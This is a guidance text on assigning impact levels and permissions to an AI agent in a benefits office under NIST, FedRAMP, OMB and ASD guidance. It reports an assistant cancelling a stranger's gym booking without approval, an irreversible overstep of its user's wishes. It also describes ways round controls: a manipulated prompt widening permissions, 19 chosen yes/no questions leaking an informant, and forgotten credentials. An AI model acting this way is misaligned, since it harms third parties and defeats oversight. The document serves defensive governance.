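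No scheme here comes with a published test of whether independent assessors reach the same result. An office can run a small test by having two people score the same ten agents from the same inventory. It should compare their individual inputs as well as the tiers, because with ARC they could disagree about half the dimensions and still both arrive at "high".

### The gym booking that nobody could undo

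The schemes all depend on the assessor knowing what a tool can do. *Information Age*'s "AI agent hacks gym to book workout" describes an Australian man, Andrew, who had an assistant running on OpenClaw book his gym classes. He was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent tested the idea by removing the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. The booking system never checked whether a user had the right to cancel someone else's reservation, according to the message quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026).

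The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) noted on 11 August that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. It cited the incident as an example of an agent achieving a goal through a shortcut that conflicts with what its user wants.

The harm was small and should get a low severity rating. The agent would score 7.4 on Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, given an impact of 2, full autonomy, one tool that reads the external timetable and one that makes reversible bookings. Treating the booking tool as irreversible would raise the score to 8.4, still well within the bottom tier.

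But an assessor would probably have misjudged the reversibility. Managing bookings is an ordinary permission, and if Andrew's agent cancelled his own class by mistake, it could usually rebook him. But it could not restore a stranger to the front of a queue. Reversibility therefore depends on the tool, whose record the agent changes, and who has the power to restore it.

If the benefits office's agent enters the wrong address for a claimant who has just written in, she may notice when she reads its reply, but a claimant who never wrote may find out only when her letters stop coming. The assessor should rate the edit tool by the second case. ASD recommends human approval particularly where an agent's actions may affect other users. The office could therefore let the agent correct the record of the verified person who wrote to it and have the database hold any other edit for a caseworker to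 approve.

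## Setting, recording and revising the category

The benefits office now has several conflicting ratings for one agent. Its security category is H-M-L, its income changes and payments are high-impact uses, and it falls anywhere from the middle tier to the top under the schemes that score actions. The office must use these ratings to decide which safeguards to require and who must approve the agent. It could take the highest rating, keep all the ratings as a profile, write rules for particular combinations of access, or rate each task and grant only the permissions that task needs.

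### Taking the highest rating

Under this rule, the benefits agent is high-impact, and it stays high-impact until the office has dealt with every rating at the top of its scale. Mild ratings can't offset a severe one. The rule adds little work because federal agencies already apply it to the three security objectives.

Taking the highest value works well within one scale but poorly across ratings that measure different things. Suppose the office disconnects the fraud notes, which returns the security category to M-M-L. The agent can still change a claimant's income, so it still has a high-impact use. An office that took the highest of all its ratings would keep the agent at high and give it the strictest security controls. Those controls do little for a claimant whose letter the agent misread. That claimant needs the agent to be tested beforehand and a way to appeal afterwards. Disconnecting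 the notes would also do nothing to lower the agent's overall rating.

### Keeping a profile

A profile lists the ratings side by side. The benefits agent's profile would be H-M-L for security, high-impact for income changes and payments, no approval required for emails or edits, and staff approval required for payments. Each entry indicates its own remedy, and the office can update one without changing the others. CNSS's rules for national security systems show that a profile can work in practice, at least for the three security objectives.

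However, a profile often can't show which of two agents is more dangerous. One agent clearly outranks another only if it rates at least as high on every entry and higher on at least one. The three security objectives alone give 27 possible codes, which form 351 pairs. In 162 of those pairs, or 46%, each code is higher than the other on at least one objective, as with H-M-L and M-H-L. A manager with time to review only one of the two agents in that example has to decide whether a leak or a false record would be worse. Adding entries for autonomy and reversibility makes such pairs more common.

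### Writing rules for combinations

The office could instead write down the combinations it considers dangerous. Meta's Rule of Two is a general rule of this kind, but it counts both the notes and the database as private data, so it doesn't account for the fact that joining them identifies informants. The office needs its own rule, such as "An agent that can read the fraud notes and any source that links case numbers to people is high impact." This rule correctly classifies six of the agent's fifteen possible sets of sources as high impact.

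A rule covering any source that links names to case numbers would include an appointments calendar that lists both, which a rule naming only the database and the mailbox would miss. This works only if the calendar's owner has recorded what it contains. Software can then check the rule whenever somebody requests a new connection, before the agent has read anything.

Rules like this cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw, and an office with 20 sources has 190 pairs to consider, so a connection that breaks no rule may still be dangerous. The office should use a short list of rules to block the worst connections immediately, and review the others.

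### Rating each task

Organizations usually grant permissions by role, because nobody could change an employee's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the task.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts a short-lived permission based on the user's request, the workflow's instructions, the tools' definitions and the environment in which the agent runs. A conventional program checks this permission before the agent changes anything. In its evaluation, the system blocked the violations that the researchers tested without rejecting harmless actions.

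The benefits office could divide its agent's work like this:

| Task | What the agent can read | What it can do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a rule | The regulations and one letter | Reply to the sender | Low |
| Correct an address | One letter and one claimant's record | Edit the address and reply | Moderate |
| Pay money the office owes | One letter, one record and a yes-or-no fraud marker | Queue one payment of up to $5,000 | Moderate |
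| Check for an investigation | The fraud notes on one case | Return yes or no | Moderate |

Explaining a rule rates low because the agent can send the letter's contents only to the person who wrote it. No task on the list requires the combination of sources that gave the agent its high rating.

These limits have to cover more than which tools an agent can use. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also includes the details of each call (such as the recipient or the amount), how much data a tool returns, and what a sub-agent receives. If an agent's task is to explain a rule, letting it use email is harmless only if it can't change the recipient.

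The main difficulty is deciding what the task is. A claimant's letter may contain several requests, and the survey warns that a manipulated prompt may request broader permissions than anyone intended. Models are also poor at choosing permissions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites one study in which coding agents often left out permissions they needed and included ones they didn't, and another in which models gave their sub-agents too much access to shared files. A fixed menu of tasks, like the one above, is safer than letting a model write each permission, though it will sometimes block a legitimate request.

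*Empirical Evaluation* predicts that its protection will hold as agents become more capable, because an agent can't misuse a credential that doesn't exist in its system. But a skilled agent may find another credential that somebody forgot to delete. An agent can also retain information after its permission to read it has expired. If it checks the fraud notes and then writes to the claimant in the same session, the notes are still in its context.

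The software that issues the permissions can still grant all of them, so the office has to rate it high even if every task it handles is low or moderate. The field also has no agreed criteria for evaluating these systems. According to the survey, evaluations should count wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

### The benefits agent under each rule

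| Rule | Result | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of all ratings | High | Disconnecting the notes and also ending every high-impact use |
| Profile | H-M-L, with high-impact uses and unapproved emails and edits | A separate remedy for each entry |
| Named combinations | High, because the notes and the database identify informants | Disconnecting the notes |
| Level per task | Low for explaining rules, moderate for the rest | Narrower permissions for a task |

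A federal office must still calculate the single level that FIPS 200 requires, but it can keep the profile alongside that level to show what to fix. It can also use a few combination rules to guard against new connections. Per-task permissions are worth building, but the office should lower a rating because of them only after someone has tried and failed to bypass them.

### Splitting the agent

A high rating brings more controls but leaves the dangerous access in place. The office could instead redesign the agent so that no part of it can reach both the notes and the database.

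Suppose it builds two agents. The correspondence agent reads the regulations, mailbox and database, and can still take all three actions. The fraud checker reads only the notes. Before the correspondence agent queues a payment, it sends the checker a case number, and the checker replies whether that claim is under investigation.

The correspondence agent has 3 × 3 = 9 access paths and (2³ − 1) × 3 = 21 combinations of sources and actions, down from 12 and 45. Counting the checker's answer as a fourth source brings the totals back to 12 and 45, but no combination identifies an informant any more. The correspondence agent is rated M-M-L, and so is the checker, because the notes alone are rated moderate and a wrong answer could stop a payment that a claimant needs.

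This result depends on what the agents can send each other. If the checker answers in free text, an attacker could get the correspondence agent to ask for the whole file, and the pair would be as dangerous as the original agent. Limiting the answers to yes or no isn't enough if the correspondence agent can choose the questions. An informant's case number is one of 400,000, and each well-chosen question can halve the possibilities, so 19 questions would be enough to find the number (2¹⁹ = 524,288), and the database would supply the name. The office has to set the question in advance and limit the answer to yes or no, using ordinary software that neither agent can change.

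The correspondence agent could still compile a list of everyone under investigation by asking the fixed question about every claimant. A limit of 200 questions a day, to match the payment limit, would make that take 2,000 days. The office should also check whether people send fraud tips to the staff mailbox. If they do, the correspondence agent can learn informants' names without the notes, and the tips need a separate address.

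A split can also lower the label without reducing the danger. The assessor should therefore first rate the two agents as if they could share everything, which gives H-M-L, and accept the lower rating only after testing the barrier between them. The agents must not share an account, a memory or readable logs. If investigators already record which cases are open, a marker in the database is a simpler way to do the checker's job, because there is no second agent to secure.

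The split doesn't change the test for effects on people's rights. The correspondence agent still changes income records, and the checker's answer may now be a principal basis for withholding a payment. The office therefore has high-impact uses in two agents instead of one.

### The six agencies' advice

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advised using agents only for low-risk tasks and avoiding broad access. Read literally, this advice rules out the benefits agent even after the split, because the correspondence agent can still read and edit 400,000 people's records. An agent that explained public regulations would probably be acceptable.

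The agencies have good reasons. Security practices, evaluation methods and standards for agents are immature, and the agencies want organizations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until these mature. The office would also gain little from a high rating if it then connected the agent to everything anyway. On this view, the office should usually respond to a high rating by removing access.

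But the agencies' guidance also covers higher-risk tasks. They recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes and that a person also approve those with high stakes, which would be unnecessary if organizations used agents only for low-risk tasks. They also tell organizations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to expand its access in phases. The advice to use agents for low-risk tasks makes most sense as a starting point that an organization needs evidence to depart from.

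The benefits office could begin with an agent that explains rules and can open only the letter it is answering. If that works, the agent could propose address changes for a caseworker to approve, and later make some of them itself. Payments would come last. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is necessary. If most letters report a change of address, an online form with a proper login might remove much of the work without any agent.

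### What the level triggers

NIST publishes a security baseline for each impact level and a privacy baseline for federal systems. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, an unofficial listing, lists 149 controls in the low security baseline and 370 in the high one. The number of access controls rises from 11 to 46. Only the high baseline includes monitoring accounts for atypical use, a control that would suit almost any agent. An office with a moderate agent can add it voluntarily.

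Under NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), the category also guides how often and how thoroughly an agency scans a system for weaknesses. The OMB label triggers its own practices, whatever the security level.

Control baselines rest on assumptions that may not hold for an agent. For example, CNSS adopted NIST's assumption that information in a system is relatively persistent. An agent may hold a claimant's file in its context for a few minutes and then discard it, and controls designed for stored records may not protect the file during that time. CNSS requires organizations to revisit their choice of controls when an assumption doesn't hold, and civilian offices would benefit from doing the same.

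SP 800-53 also lets agencies subdivide a level. A moderate system can be low-moderate, moderate-moderate or high-moderate, and a high system can be divided the same way. The office could rate an agent low-moderate if it only reads and answers mail, and high-moderate if it can also edit records and queue payments. It could then review the high-moderate agent sooner.

NIST doesn't define the boundaries between these sublevels, so one office may rate a system high-moderate while another rates the same system moderate-moderate. NIST suggests that for especially valuable systems, organizations may focus on complexity, aggregation and exchanges of information, which also make broad access dangerous. An office could base its sublevels on those features and on whether the agent can take irreversible actions without approval. The sublevels help an office set priorities and tailor controls, but the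 system still starts from the baseline for its main level. NIST also lets agencies use CNSS's separate objectives for this extra detail.

### A cloud product's class is not the agent's level

Many agencies will buy their agents as cloud services. FedRAMP, the federal program that assesses the security of such services, used to label them low, moderate or high, but it has used classes instead since new rules took effect on 4 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), Classes B, C and D replace low, moderate and high, and Class A is a new transitional class for providers working towards a higher one.

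FedRAMP changed the terms partly because people misunderstood the old ones. A "FedRAMP authorization" never accepted the risk for the whole government, but according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people believed it did. A certified service is one component of an agency's system. FIPS 200 requires the agency to set that system's impact level itself, and FedRAMP (2026) requires the agency to complete its own authorization before using the service.

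Suppose the benefits office runs its agent on a Class C service. The class describes how well the provider secures the service, and the provider doesn't know that the office has connected fraud notes to it. On the same service, the original agent is still H-M-L and the split version is M-M-L. A Class D service wouldn't make it safer to connect either agent to the notes, and it wouldn't turn a harmless agent into a high-impact system.

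If the office keeps the original agent, it has a high-impact system that relies on a service built to the equivalent of moderate. FedRAMP forbids agencies to require additional security information from the provider unless the agency head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. Disconnecting the notes is faster than waiting for a higher class of certification, which could take time. As of July, FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot Class D under its new certification process late in the year and offer it formally in early 2027.

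FedRAMP advises agencies not to authorize a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the provider is actively seeking a higher class, so the office should record the date the 12 months end in the agent's file.

### NIST's unfinished overlays for agents

An overlay adapts the general controls to a particular technology by selecting, changing or adding to them. NIST is developing overlays for AI, which would spare each office from deciding alone how a control written for ordinary software applies to an agent. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026 to comply with the presidential order on terminology.

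The project proposes separate overlays for single agents and for several agents working together, but NIST hasn't posted a draft of either. The only overlay text on the page is an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications. If the benefits office splits its agent into several, it will probably need the multi-agent overlay.

An office will still have to choose the impact level itself once the overlays are finished. The overlays will help it adapt its controls after that, and NIST says organizations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them. Until the overlays are finished, the office has to adapt the controls itself and record what it changed.

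### What to put in the record

NIST requires an agency to document the security category and the reasons for it in the system's security plan. The authorizing official or a representative must approve the category. For an agent, the record also has to show which permissions the category covers. The table gives the entries for the original benefits agent.

| Entry | Benefits agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose and owner | Answers claimants, corrects records and pays money owed; a named manager is responsible |
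| Access | Four sources and three actions, through its own account; date of the last access test |
| Sources outsiders can influence | Mailbox, database and possibly the fraud notes |
| Enforced limits | 200 payments a day of up to $5,000 each; who can change this |
| Security category | H-M-L, using the broad reading of "unauthorized" |
| Reason for the highest rating | The notes identify informants when joined to the database or mailbox |
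| High-impact uses | Income changes, payments and withheld payments |
| Actions without approval | Emails, which nobody can recall, and edits |
| Model | Name, version and the developer's rating of its hacking ability |
| Safeguards | Staff approval of payments, listed separately because it doesn't lower the level |
| Decision | Disconnect the notes before launch, then rate the agent again |
| Approval and review | Names, dates, any disagreement and the changes that require a new rating |

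This record should let a second assessor reach the same category or see exactly where they disagree. The most useful entry is the reason for the highest rating. If the file lists only "high", a later manager won't know that the notes caused the rating and may spend money on controls that leave the notes connected. The file should also include disagreements, since an official who thought $1 million a day was a major loss may turn out to be right.

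The list of permissions should be in a form that software can read. FedRAMP already requires agencies' governance and inventory tools to handle machine-readable files. If the benefits office exports its agent's live permissions every night and compares them with the record, it can find a new connection the next morning instead of at the next annual review.

### Changes that require a new rating

NIST tells agencies to revisit the category throughout a system's life and to update the risk assessment after significant changes to the system or its surroundings. NIST lets each organization decide how often to make regular updates, but for an agent, updating after significant changes matters more than the regular schedule.

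| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New tool | Every source with the new action. A fourth action raises the benefits agent's combinations from 45 to 60. |
| New source | What links it to the other sources, and whether outsiders can write to it. A fifth source raises the combinations from 45 to 93. |
| New model | Whether it can get past limits that stopped the old one, and whether it makes more mistakes |
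| Memory | What the agent could carry from one claimant's case into another |
| Sub-agent | What it can reach, and whether limits apply to each agent or to the group |
| Wider purpose | Whether the new use affects anyone's rights or safety |

Most of these reviews can be short. If the office adds a second set of public regulations, the assessor can confirm in a few minutes that it doesn't link to anything and that outsiders can't edit it. Adding memory calls for a longer review, because memory undoes any limit that applies to one session. The agent could read a fraud note on Monday and use it in an email on Thursday.

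Some changes happen outside the agent, so its own settings won't show them. The database's owner may add a column of bank details, or the payments team may raise the daily limit. The cloud provider may add a feature, which is one reason FedRAMP wants agencies to review each of the provider's regular reports for changes in risk. The office should ask the owners of connected systems to tell the agent's manager about such changes.

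Removing access is also a reason to rate the agent again. If disconnecting something dangerous never lowers the category, managers have less reason to do it.

### Connectors that users add themselves

Some agents let employees connect their own folders, calendars and applications. Suppose the benefits office allows this and a caseworker attaches a shared folder to the agent. The Executive Office of the President's memo M-25-21 requires a new assessment of a high-impact use after a "significant modification". The memo defines this as an update to an AI application, or to the conditions or context of its use, that meaningfully changes its impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading.

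Whether a connector qualifies depends on how it changes the agent's impact, regardless of whether a caseworker or an administrator adds it. A calendar of public holidays wouldn't alter that impact, but a folder of home visit records would, because an assessment based on four sources would no longer describe what the agent can find out. A connector that let the agent change benefit amounts would also qualify, even if it contained no new data.

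Small additions are harder to judge. If 40 caseworkers each attach one folder, no single folder may be significant, but together the folders could give the agent an informal copy of the fraud notes. The memo has no rule for counting gradual changes. The sensible reading is to compare the agent with the version that the office last assessed, not with the previous day's version. Otherwise the office could change the agent completely through small steps, none of which counts as a significant modification.

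Not knowing about the connectors doesn't excuse an office. For high-impact uses, the Executive Office of the President requires monitoring that can detect changes to the system, its context and its data after deployment. The memo's table of deadlines also requires reports to OMB on waivers and on decisions about high-impact status within 30 days of a significant modification. A caseworker could therefore start the 30-day period by adding a connector, without realizing it.

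Controlling connectors in advance is easier. The office could let employees choose from a list of connectors that an assessor has already checked in combination with the agent's other sources, and block the rest until someone reviews them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend an approved list of tools and versions, and say agents should never be able to change their own privileges. Blocking connectors will annoy employees who want one today, so the office needs to review ordinary requests quickly. If the review takes months, people will copy the files they need into a folder the agent can already read.

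### Signs that the category is wrong

Permissions that the agent never uses are the easiest sign of excess access to find. Suppose the logs show that in three months the agent opened the fraud notes 1,200 times but used only whether each case was open or closed. The rating is correct for the agent's current access, but the agent needs less. Before removing an unused permission, the office should ask whether the agent occasionally needs it, for example for an annual correction of payments. If so, staff could grant it for that week.

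Actions outside the recorded purpose are more serious. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats consequential actions outside an agent's intended scope as a main risk, whether they come from an attack, bad instructions or errors that build up over several steps. If the benefits agent starts emailing employers to confirm claimants' wages, the emails may be useful, but the office should stop them until someone has rated their impact.

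Refused actions also deserve attention. An agent that repeatedly tries to open a blocked database hasn't caused any harm, but its attempts show what it would do if the block failed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prioritizing cases where a guardrail stopped the agent or a person rejected its action. It can also be a warning if staff approve every payment within seconds, because the office can then no longer cite their review as justification for the payments.

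A category can also become too low because others start to depend on the agent. In the six agencies' example of the purchasing agent, other agents gradually came to rely on its output and trust its actions. If the benefits office's payment software stopped checking the agent's income figures before accepting them, a false entry would do more damage, even though the agent's own permissions hadn't changed. The low availability rating also depends on staff being able to take over for a day, so it stops being accurate once the office has reassigned the people who knew how to do the work.
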